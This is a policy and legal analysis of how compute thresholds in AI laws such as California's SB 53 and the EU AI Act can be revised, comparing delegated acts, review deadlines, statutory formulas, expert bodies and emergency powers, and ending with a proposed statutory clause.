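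Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, make the fullest case for letting an agency update the number. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering what legislators meant it to cover. They warned that update powers tend to drop out of bills unless someone champions them. They cited SB 1047, saying its final draft adjusted only for inflation. In fact, the text that passed required yearly updates to both compute thresholds, but five months later SB 53 did lose its update power, as they had warned.

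Arnold and Bernardo suggest a remedy for each objection. Reviews on a fixed schedule would make changes predictable. A clause stating the law's purpose could stop an agency from applying the law too broadly, for example by limiting updates to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. To address the lack of expertise, they recommend choosing a competent agency and giving it enough staff, data and outside advice.

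The July version of SB 53 already included a stated purpose and a list of criteria, but it lacked a competent, adequately funded agency and a firm duty to update the threshold every year. The Legislature could have fixed these faults and moved the power to revise the threshold to a better body instead of removing it. Removing it looks more like a concession made to pass the bill than a judgment that legislators would do the job better.

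Even if it rushed, a California agency would need three or four months to revise the threshold by regulation, about as long as the Legislature would need to pass an urgency statute. The state's rulemaking law requires at least 45 days for public comment and then gives a state office 30 working days to review the result. The agency's advantage is that it wouldn't need a two-thirds vote in both houses or have to compete with other bills for the Legislature's time.

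### California's proposals of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a stronger law. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself.

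If "all AI companies" is read literally, the baseline standards would apply regardless of a model's training compute, so those duties would also cover models below 10^26. But applying them to every small company that trains a model would be expensive, so legislators would probably come under pressure to add an exemption, which would introduce a new threshold.

The proposals would also give the state the kind of discretion that the Legislature removed from SB 53 fourteen months earlier. An official who can order a shutdown has far more power over a developer than one who can change a definition. The Government Operations Agency, which would have set the thresholds under SB 1047, wrote the proposals with outside experts. The proposals need legislation to take effect, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, just as the Department of Technology's first report is due.

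## How can the EU change its threshold, and has it done so?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation, probably in about nine months if it moves quickly. It has had this power since August 2024 and had apparently not used it by early December 2026. During that time, the EU proposed, negotiated and passed a wide-ranging amendment to the Act in just over eight months, so slow procedure explains little of the delay.

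### Delegated acts and implementing acts

EU laws often leave some matters to the Commission, the EU's executive body. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this in two ways, which differ mainly in who supervises the Commission.

Under Article 290 of the treaty, Parliament and the Council can let the Commission amend or supplement "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission does this by delegated act, which can change the wording of the law itself. Because the Commission is doing part of the legislature's work, Parliament and the Council can each veto the act or take the power back.

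Under Article 291, member states normally carry out EU laws themselves, but when a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, the legislature can have the Commission set them in an implementing act. Because the Commission is then doing the member states' work, committees of their representatives vote on its drafts, a system known as comitology.

The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, as Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires, under the procedure in Article 97. Much of the EU's technical law is instead made through implementing acts, which go through comitology. An implementing act cannot amend the text of a law, and the figure of 10^25 is in the text of Article 51(2). In a set of answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that it can adapt itself.

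### From a draft to a new threshold

The Commission starts by gathering evidence and writing a draft, and no law limits how long this takes. For the compute threshold, some of this work is already done, because the Commission's science service published the study by Erben and colleagues in 2025. If the Commission expects large economic effects, it may also prepare an impact assessment, which can add many months.

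Article 97 then requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by each member state, who advise but don't vote. The European Commission says the AI Board also discusses draft delegated acts. The Board has a representative from each member state, and it too can only advise. The Commission normally posts the draft online for public comment for four weeks. Unlike an American agency, it doesn't have to answer every comment that raises a material point.

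Next, the Commission's departments agree on a final text, translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages, and the Commission adopts it.

Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The current wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July 2026 amending law. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs a qualified majority, which has to include countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third, so they can't block the act alone. Neither institution can rewrite the act, so each has to accept or reject the Commission's number. If both announce early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

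Finally, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. The act takes effect on the date set in its text or, if none is set, 20 days after publication.

In the table below, the objection periods come from Article 97, and the one-month period for public feedback comes from the Commission's usual practice. The other entries are assumptions.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
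| Gather evidence and draft the act | 2 months | 9 months |
| Consult member states' experts | 1 month | 3 months |
| Public feedback | 1 month | 1 month |
| Revise, translate and adopt | 1 month | 4 months |
| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 9 months | 24 months |

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulates online platforms and lets the Commission write rules on researchers' access to their data, with the same three-month objection period. The Commission published a draft delegated act in October 2024 and adopted it in July 2025, and the rules took effect that October. Excluding the initial drafting, this took 12 months, compared with 7 in the fast case and 15 in the slow one.

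The AI Act's threshold is supposed to follow the most advanced models, so it should keep up with the size of the largest training runs, which grows about 4.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, the right threshold would rise about three-fold in the nine months of the fast case, which is roughly within a three-fold tolerance. In the 24 months of the slow case it would rise about 21-fold, exceeding even a ten-fold tolerance, which would be reached after 18 months.

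A fast delegated act takes about as long as a fast American rulemaking, and a slow one takes about a year less than a typical contested American rule. The Commission also faces less legal risk than an American agency. If a lower threshold brought a developer under stricter rules, the developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the act, but the lawsuit wouldn't automatically suspend it. EU judges tend to overturn complex technical assessments only for obvious errors.

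Some EU laws let the Commission put an urgent delegated act into force at once and repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 has no such option. If a single model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would do better to designate that model than to change the threshold.

### What the Commission cannot change

The treaty reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice struck down rules on intercepting boats at sea, which the Council had adopted as a technical addition to an existing border law. The Court held that the rules involved political choices and affected people's fundamental rights, so the legislature had to adopt them.

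A move from 10^25 to 10^26 operations should pass this test easily, because Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to amend the thresholds. The Commission may also "supplement benchmarks and indicators" under the same paragraph, so it could probably add a capability test alongside training compute. It is less clear whether it could drop compute altogether. It could not use Article 51(3) to add new duties for developers or to abandon the idea of systemic risk.

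The Commission's power to amend the thresholds has a narrow purpose, which is to make them "reflect the state of the art". That suits a threshold that follows the frontier, but not one that follows a fixed dangerous capability. By the earlier arithmetic, a threshold of the second kind should now be about 5 × 10^22. This would cover hundreds of models nowhere near the state of the art, and a developer could plausibly argue that only the legislature can make such a change.

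Parliament and the Council granted the Commission this power for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time. Any change already made to the threshold would stay in force, but further changes would require new legislation.

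### How comitology works

Implementing acts follow the procedures in Regulation 182/2011. The AI Act uses the examination procedure, the stricter of the regulation's two main procedures. The Commission sends its draft to a committee with one representative from each member state, normally at least 14 days before the committee meets. A Commission official chairs the meeting but doesn't vote.

The committee decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt the draft if such a majority votes for it and cannot adopt it if such a majority votes against it. Often neither side has enough votes, in which case the Commission may adopt the draft, with some exceptions. For example, it may not do so if more than half of the member states oppose the draft or if the act concerns the protection of human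 health or safety.

If a draft is blocked, the Commission can amend and resubmit it, or refer it to an appeal committee, where member states usually have more senior representatives. The appeal committee normally meets between two and six weeks later and votes under the same majority rule. If the appeal committee also reaches no decision, the Commission may adopt the draft.

Parliament has no veto in comitology. Either Parliament or the Council can object that a draft goes beyond the powers in the underlying law. The Commission must then reconsider the draft but can still adopt it.

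In the AI Act, implementing acts mostly deal with how institutions and companies carry out the rules. They cover, for instance, access to the AI Office's case files and the national "sandboxes" where companies test AI systems under supervision. The Commission may also use one to impose common rules on labeling AI-generated content if the industry's voluntary code proves inadequate. The 2026 amendment ended the use of implementing acts to approve codes of practice, a change the Council of the EU linked to the codes' limited legal effect.

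The first implementing act under the AI Act, which set up a scientific panel of independent experts, gives a rough idea of how long the process takes. The Commission published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the final version less than five months later, in March 2025. The estimates in the next table use the same assumptions as before for drafting, feedback, adoption and publication. For the committee stage, they allow one month in the fast case and five months in the slow case, to cover repeated meetings and an appeal.

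| | Delegated act | Implementing act |
|---|---|---|
| Can it amend the text of a law? | Yes, in non-essential parts | No |
| Who can block it? | Parliament or the Council, after the Commission adopts it | The committee of member states, before the Commission adopts it |
| What does blocking take? | 361 members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council | A qualified majority against, or in some cases just the lack of one in favor |
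| Fast case | 9 months | 6 months |
| Slow case | 24 months | 20 months |

Comitology would therefore save three or four months. But it would give governments that oppose a new threshold more influence, because a large minority can stop a draft from winning a qualified majority. To block a delegated act, opponents need a majority of their own, which they rarely assemble.

### Is the Commission obliged to act?

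Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the text as of July 27, 2026, still has this wording and the 10^25 threshold.

In EU legislation, "shall" normally creates a duty. Some wording in the Act is weaker. Under Article 30(2), for example, the Commission "is empowered to adopt" delegated acts updating a list of AI system types, so it can choose not to. Article 2(13), added by the 2026 amendment, is stronger and requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027, to reduce overlap between the AI Act and product-safety law. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and its duty arises only once a change is necessary.

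The Commission is the first to judge whether the threshold needs to change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that the Commission may choose when to adopt secondary legislation where the law is silent on timing. But Article 51(3) gives some guidance on timing by tying changes to the state of the art. Whether 10^25 still reflects the state of the art is partly a question of fact, and a court could review the Commission's answer.

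A claimant would have some good evidence, since the threshold dates from 2023 and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it in 2025. The Commission could reply that Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models has since made the evidence mixed. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Those two developments would justify moving the threshold in opposite directions, so a judge could find that it is out of date without being able to tell whether it should rise or fall.

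Article 265 of the treaty lets any member state, Parliament or the Council sue an EU institution that fails to act. The claimant must first formally ask the Commission to act, and can go to court if the Commission hasn't defined its position within two months. Suing is much harder for companies and campaign groups, which generally have to show that the missing act would have concerned them directly and individually. An AI safety group almost certainly couldn't show this, and few developers could.

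Sweden won a case like this against the Commission in December 2015. An EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the December 2013 deadline and argued that it first needed to finish an impact assessment. The General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, because the deadline was clear and the legislation made no exception for impact assessments.

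The Commission took 21 months after the judgment to adopt the criteria, in September 2017. They began to apply in June 2018, four and a half years after the original deadline. Over a delay that long, a threshold meant to track the largest training runs would be off by a factor of almost 1,000.

A lawsuit over the AI threshold would be harder to win than Sweden's, because Article 51(3) sets no deadline. Even a successful claimant would get only a ruling that the Commission had to act, because a court can't set the threshold. The Commission probably has a legal duty to keep the threshold current, but hardly anyone can enforce it.

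### What the Commission has done since 2024

In a paper dated January 20, 2025, within six months of the power taking effect, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators for systemic risk. It wanted the update by August 2 of that year, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported on the paper for MLex, a regulatory news service, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.

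The threshold had not changed by August 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in late July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at an AI Board meeting on September 18. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that their model poses systemic risk. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

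The briefing may have been delayed. The European Commission lists no AI Board meeting in September 2025, and the Board next met on October 24. The Commission could have briefed member states then or in some other way, but no change to the threshold followed.

In February 2026 MLex obtained an internal note listing the Commission's priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the Act. According to LexisNexis's summary of the report, the top priority was an implementing act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and a review of the compute threshold was also among the priorities. The Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, along with reporting on energy use and codes of practice. The planned review was the nearest the Commission had come to a plan to change the threshold, but a review can end without a change. Putting off the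 criteria also made the Commission less likely to add capability benchmarks when it reconsidered the threshold.

Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of whether the EU could keep its rules adaptable and still give companies legal predictability.

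The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act to change it. It has been working on other rules under the Act, including a draft on enforcement against AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to.

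Of the three parts of revision lag, the EU had completed the first, noticing the problem, by January 2025 at the latest. Since then it has been stuck on the second, choosing a new number. The third, the formal steps that take up most of the discussion of delegated acts, has not started. At Epoch AI's rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 19-fold in the 23 months or so after France's request.

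### The Digital Omnibus

Meanwhile, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, carries the same date. Because the Omnibus was ordinary legislation, Parliament and the Council had to agree on the same text.

The amendment's main aim was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Many of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. If the amendment came too late, companies would have to follow the rules before the standards were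 finished.

Because of that deadline, the Danish presidency of the Council of the EU told member states in a paper that it wanted to move swiftly on the extensions, and it asked for their first views while they were still studying the proposal. The Council settled its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that one negotiating session ended without a deal after hours of talks, mainly because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on May 13. The signed text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates Parliament's position to June 16, the Council's decision to June 29 and the law itself to July 8. The law came into force on July 27, six days before the deadline.

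The Omnibus, a full amendment, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. Changing one number by delegated act, a procedure designed to be faster, would take about seven months from the first draft, even if the process moved quickly.

The Omnibus did not change Article 51. It replaced three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two unrelated powers to adopt delegated acts. The power to change the compute threshold still has a five-year term, can still be revoked, and is still subject to an objection period of three months, extendable by another three.

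Parliament and the Council could presumably have used the Omnibus to set a new threshold, or a deadline for the Commission to revise the existing one. They gave the Commission such a deadline for its delegated acts on product safety. They also included a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, an issue that Spain had pressed during the negotiations. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland opposed adding anything that could complicate the process and push adoption closer to August, and Belgium wanted action on such images without delaying the rest. The law was still finished on time with the ban included.

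### Procedure or political will?

By December 2026 the Commission had held the power to change the threshold for 28 months. Even a slow revision, with an extended objection period, takes only 24 months, so one begun on the first day could have been finished by August 2026. The procedure therefore hasn't caused the delay so far, though it may well be too slow to keep revising the threshold in future.

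The Omnibus is an imperfect comparison because a deadline gave every institution a reason to compromise, and because postponing duties requires much less technical evidence than choosing a compute threshold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus's changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. The example therefore shows that the EU can legislate quickly when delay would be harmful, but it does not show that the EU can quickly settle a disputed technical question.

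Leaving the threshold alone has no comparable drawback for the Commission. The old number stays in force, and a lawsuit against it is unlikely to succeed soon. The old number is also too low for a rule that tracks the most advanced models, so it covers models that could be exempt. Companies complain about that, but it looks less dangerous than failing to cover an advanced model.

Lack of staff is another possible cause. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people just before enforcement began, about one for each of the 33 models Epoch AI had placed at or above 10^25 by mid-2025. Officials preparing to enforce the Act may have had little time to revise it. But a small team is also a reason to raise the threshold, since every additional model above it means more work. The Omnibus requires the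 EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the budget.

The Commission may also have hesitated because it didn't know which number to choose. If it had moved the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, Kaplan's disclosure would have made the decision look like a mistake within about a year. Waiting avoided that error, but it is hard to give the Commission much credit, because it had already been putting off a decision for well over a year when the disclosure came in December 2026.

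The larger part of the explanation is probably that no institution with the power to change the threshold treated doing so as urgent. France and Germany wanted a higher number but don't seem to have taken the Commission to court or insisted on a change in the Omnibus. Parliament and the Council left the matter to the Commission, which listed a review among its priorities but then made no commitment.

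If the Commission published a draft in December 2026 and met no resistance, the new threshold would take effect in about July 2027. The Commission could follow the advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 and use individual designations to cover the leading models that fell below it, or it could keep 10^25 and add benchmarks to separate old models from dangerous ones. France and Germany would probably prefer the higher threshold, which would free more companies from the rules. Adding benchmarks would need more evidence, and the Commission put off part of that work in February.

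## Which ways of delegating revision have kept thresholds current?

For 28 months, the European Commission has had the power to change its threshold and has not used it, so granting a power isn't enough to keep a threshold current. A legislature can also specify how revision happens by writing a formula that moves the number automatically, setting deadlines for reviews, giving the work to a standing expert body, or letting an official act temporarily in an emergency. Judging by precedent, formulas have by far the best record. Deadlines have a poor record, at least where missing one had no effect on the threshold.

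### A formula in the statute

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold, which regulators have to update, from a dynamic one, which changes according to a set rule. The US and the EU chose fixed thresholds for compute, while American merger law uses a dynamic threshold.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait before completing it. When Congress created this duty in 1976, the main threshold was a deal worth $15 million. It stayed there until 2000, when Congress raised it to $50 million and required yearly adjustments in line with gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current figure as $133.9 million. This two-page notice came out on January 16, 2026, and the new figure took effect on February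 17. According to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), the threshold tends to rise every year except in recessions.

Congress wrote the formula and the Commission only does the arithmetic, so a court has almost nothing to review. By contrast, the Texas judge who struck down the Labor Department's 2024 overtime rule objected to its automatic increases, which the department, not Congress, had written.

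However, the merger threshold has grown only about 2.7-fold in more than two decades. A compute threshold with six-fold annual drift would grow that much in under seven months, so an AI threshold set by formula would need updating more than once a year.

Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. When Grok-3 came out in February 2025, that would have given 4.6 × 10^25 operations, between the European and American numbers. They raise three objections to their own suggestion:

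- Developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they finished a model.
- Leading companies could time or shape their disclosures to move it.
- It would miss gains in algorithmic efficiency.

The uncertainty is tolerable because the record for the largest training run normally only goes up, so an unexpected change would usually free a developer from duties rather than add them.

Strategic disclosure is harder to dismiss. No merging company can noticeably change gross national product, but a single AI developer can set the record for training compute. If the threshold is a tenth of that record, the developer can't exempt its largest model, but it could exempt its smaller ones by announcing an enormous run that raises the threshold. It could also keep quiet about the run so that its rivals stay covered. Legislators could reduce this problem by using only figures that developers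 must report under penalty. They could also use the trend across many frontier models, which Erben and colleagues consider more robust than a single run.

Neither change would make the formula account for efficiency. If a company completed a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 and exempt most 2026 Claude models. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should be able to adjust even a dynamic threshold.

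For a rule aimed at a fixed capability, legislators could instead schedule a decline. Suppose the threshold falls by a factor *s* each year while the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor *g*. Only the mismatch between the two rates then builds up, so the longest acceptable lag before someone has to intervene becomes

*L* = ln *k* / |ln *g* − ln *s*|

where *k* is, as before, the largest tolerable error. With a six-fold schedule and a ten-fold tolerance, the threshold would last 23 months even if efficiency actually improved 20-fold a year. A fixed threshold would last nine.

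The schedule can also lower the threshold too fast. If efficiency stopped improving, a fixed threshold would stay correct, while the scheduled one would be ten times too low after 15 months. But even an inaccurate schedule drifts more slowly than a fixed threshold whenever *g* is greater than the square root of *s*. For a six-fold schedule, that means efficiency gains of more than about 2.4-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are well above that, but not all of their range is.

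### A review deadline

Congress has tried to keep the national limits on air pollution current by requiring the EPA to review them every five years. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives, looking for programs that both committed in advance to re-examining a rule and gathered new evidence for doing so. They found only five, and considered the air-quality reviews probably the most fully developed.

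The reviews have led the EPA to change what it measures as well as the numerical limit, and a compute rule may also need both kinds of change. Early limits on particle pollution counted all suspended particles. As evidence grew that small particles did the most harm, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometers and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt this would have happened as readily without compulsory reviews. Congress also paid for a ten-year research program on the questions that coming reviews would have to answer.

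But the EPA has seldom been on time. It did issue the original limits within the 120 days that Congress allowed in 1970. Congress then required it to review all six limits by the end of 1980, but it finished only one by then, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). Two more were four years late, and GAO expected the other three in 1989. Reviews inside and outside the agency took longer than planned, and senior officials kept changing. The EPA also waited for new studies, which then needed their own reviews and comments. An agency revising a compute threshold would constantly be tempted to wait for new evidence too, because another important model is always about to come out.

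Yeatman (2014), in *Deadline Citizen Suits*, counted 200 duties that the EPA completed between 1993 and 2013 under three clean-air programs, including the air-quality reviews. The EPA completed 196 late, by an average of 2,072 days. Yeatman worked for a free-market think tank critical of such regulation, but the GAO had earlier counted 195 of 208 actions late in one of the programs. Yeatman attributes the delays to Congress repeatedly adding deadlines without the money to meet them.

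Anyone can sue the EPA over a missed deadline, and the EPA has almost no defense, so the court mostly decides how much more time to allow. In 1993 the American Lung Association sued over the particle limits, which the EPA had last revised in 1987 using a 1982 scientific review. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found in October 1994 that the agency had "nullified" Congress's scheme (*American Lung Association v. Browner*, 1994). The EPA wanted until December 1998, but the judge gave it until January 1997, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994). The EPA issued the new limits in July 1997, ten years after the previous ones.

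The next round went much the same way. Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013) reports that environmental groups sued in 2003 and obtained a binding timetable. The EPA finished in October 2006, four years late, and in 2009 an appeals court sent the result back for more work. In 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity (2022) again asked a court to enforce the five-year deadline, this time for limits on three pollutants.

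The EPA came closer to the schedule with ozone. It set the current ozone limit in 2015 and reviewed it in 2020, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). In 2020 it also finished reviewing the particle limit, which dated from 2012, and it kept both limits unchanged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020), the EPA had moved in 2018 to speed up its reviews, and at the same time disbanded a panel of scientists that had advised its staff. A deadline can get a review finished without making the agency examine the evidence closely.

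Lawsuits also help only when someone wants the result. By April 2026 reviews were overdue for five of the six pollutants, and nobody was suing to force them. Jenner & Block attributes the lack of lawsuits to environmental groups' fear of what the Trump administration would decide. The administration had meanwhile asked a court to strike down the stricter 2024 particle limit, which would have spared it a new rulemaking. The court refused in June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Some legislators want to relax the deadline. In January 2026 a House committee approved clean-air bills on party-line votes (Reilly, 2026, *Committee approves Clean Air Act changes in contentious markup*). Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* says the changes include a ten-year review cycle.

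For the AI Act, Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast efficiency is rising. If the regulator could change the number on each review date, drift of six-fold a year would never make it more than about 2.4 times too high. But a review that came 2,072 days late would leave it wrong by a factor of about 26,000. Compute reviews should be simpler than air-quality reviews, but they would need to be far simpler to keep the threshold current.

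Erben and colleagues also worry that developers would time their work and disclosures around known review dates, and that even regular reviews might be too slow. They propose allowing emergency changes between reviews. They also propose publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold, because training runs take two to six months and developers need to plan.

The bigger weakness is that the old threshold stays in force when the agency does nothing. An expiry date would prevent that but create other problems. If the law covered nobody after the threshold expired, developers would gain from every delay in replacing it. Covering everybody instead would mean that even students needed safety frameworks.

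A default value works better because it can be unwelcome but still reasonable. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages, and banned the burial of any listed waste that still had no standard by May 1990. Waste companies then had as much reason as environmental groups to want the standards finished, and the EPA completed the last batch on time. Similarly, the law could halve the compute threshold on the review date unless the agency sets another number. Developers who disliked that default would press the agency to act, and nobody would have to sue.

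### A standing expert body

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body. Its permanent staff would follow how compute relates to capability, rather than start again at each review, and could work with their counterparts abroad. They accept that continuous assessment would be expensive and would leave developers less certain when the threshold might change. Companies could also try to influence the assessment by revealing capabilities at convenient moments without releasing the models.

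Such a body would shorten the time it takes to notice the problem and choose a number, but would not by itself shorten the legal step. In the typical contested American case, building the record takes 18 of the 36 months and answering comments takes another eight. If a standing body cut each of those to three months, the total would fall to 16 months. At six-fold annual drift, the threshold would still be about 11 times too high, just outside a ten-fold tolerance even on this generous assumption. In the EU, removing the drafting stage would leave 7 to 15 months.

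A committee of independent scientists has advised the air-quality program since the 1970s, and its advice has been useful but not decisive. In 2005 it recommended an annual particle limit of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic meter, but the EPA chose 15. Challengers could cite the committee's disagreement in court, but the higher limit had been in force for more than two years when they won.

Saving more time would require letting the body's finding change the threshold directly. American law allows something close to this. Under the 2010 health-care law, insurers must cover a preventive service without charge if a task force of volunteer experts rates it highly enough. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected employers' argument that experts with so much power needed Senate confirmation. It reasoned that the health secretary can dismiss the experts at will and can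 block a recommendation before it takes effect.

Congress could set up an AI board in the same way and exempt its findings from notice and comment. It would probably have to put the board inside a government agency, since giving binding power to a private body raises further constitutional problems. The board would then be less independent, because an official who could fire its members or veto its threshold could also block any revision.

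EU law is stricter. Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has stopped EU institutions from giving outside bodies wide discretion. In 2014 it let the EU's financial-markets agency ban certain trades in emergencies, because the legislation tightly limited when and how the agency could do so. But an expert body can't amend the text of the AI Act, and the Act's scientific panel can only warn the AI Office about a model. A panel's finding could change the threshold only if Parliament and the Council first rewrote Article 51 to replace the number with precise criteria.

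The strongest argument against this approach is that it creates an expensive institution whose advice politicians can ignore. That is fair if the body only advises, but its advice becomes harder to ignore if the agency must either adopt the recommended number by a set date or publish its reasons for refusing.

### A temporary emergency power

American drug law has dealt with a faster version of the problem. In the early 1980s the government typically took 6 to 12 months to ban a new drug after the police identified it. Underground chemists exploited the delay by slightly altering the molecule of a banned drug, and by the time the government banned the new version they were selling another. Nvidia later did something similar when it altered a chip to stay under an export limit.

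In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must consider how people are abusing the drug and what risk it poses, publish a notice, inform the health department and wait at least 30 days. The ban originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Since 2012 it has lasted two years and can be extended by one more. The government is supposed to use that time for the ordinary procedure.

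The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Toubys, who had made a stimulant while it was temporarily banned, argued that Congress had given away its power to define crimes. The Court held that the hazard test and the required factors limited the Attorney General enough. The statute bars lawsuits against a temporary order itself, but the Court accepted this because defendants can contest the order when prosecuted. If the Constitution allows an official to create a temporary crime this way, it should allow an official to lower a reporting threshold temporarily.

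An AI agency with this power could cut a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in little more than a month, compared with 10 months for a fast rulemaking. The drug law's three-year maximum would also be just long enough to cover a typical contested rulemaking. But the power suits only emergencies, which, as with the good cause exception, would probably include an alarming discovery about one model but not routine efficiency gains. An agency that treated routine gains as emergencies would risk having a court narrow the power.

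Critics can object that temporary measures tend to last. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban, then made it permanent in July 2025. Each extension needed a vote, so Congress had more control over the ban than over the letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline. A statute for AI could go further by forbidding renewal and letting developers challenge an order immediately. Erben and colleagues mention emergency adjustments only as a supplement to other methods, which seems the right role for them.

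### Comparing the designs

The lags below assume an American agency, except where the table names the EU. The other columns are judgments.

| Design | Likely lag | Legal exposure | Predictability | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the statute | About a month after the yearly or half-yearly figure | Very low, because Congress chose the number | High for a fixed schedule, lower if tied to the largest run | Almost none for a schedule, considerable for the largest known run |
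| Review deadline | Six months on paper, often years in practice, unless a default applies | Ordinary challenges to each new number, plus suits over missed dates | Developers know the date but not the number | Moderate, since developers can time their disclosures |
| Standing expert body | About 16 months if contested (7 to 15 in the EU), or a month or two if its finding binds | Ordinary if it advises, higher if its finding binds | Fairly low | Moderate, through selective disclosure and political appointments |
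| Emergency power | One to two months | Moderate, and lower if the statute defines the hazard closely | Low, but rarely used | Little for developers, more for officials |

### A combined clause

The designs fail in different ways, so a statute can combine them to let one compensate where another fails. The clause below is for a rule that targets a fixed capability. It assumes that 10^25 is the correct threshold on the day the rule takes effect.

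1. This Act covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
2. Every six months, that number falls by half.
3. Before each of those dates, an expert board within the agency shall publish its estimate of the correct number. The agency may then move the new number up to four-fold toward the estimate, by order and without notice and comment.
4. If the agency finds that a model below the threshold creates an imminent hazard to public safety, it may lower the number further after 30 days' notice. The order expires after 12 months and the agency may not renew it.
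5. The number may not fall below 10^23. The agency may make any other change, including a change of measure, through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

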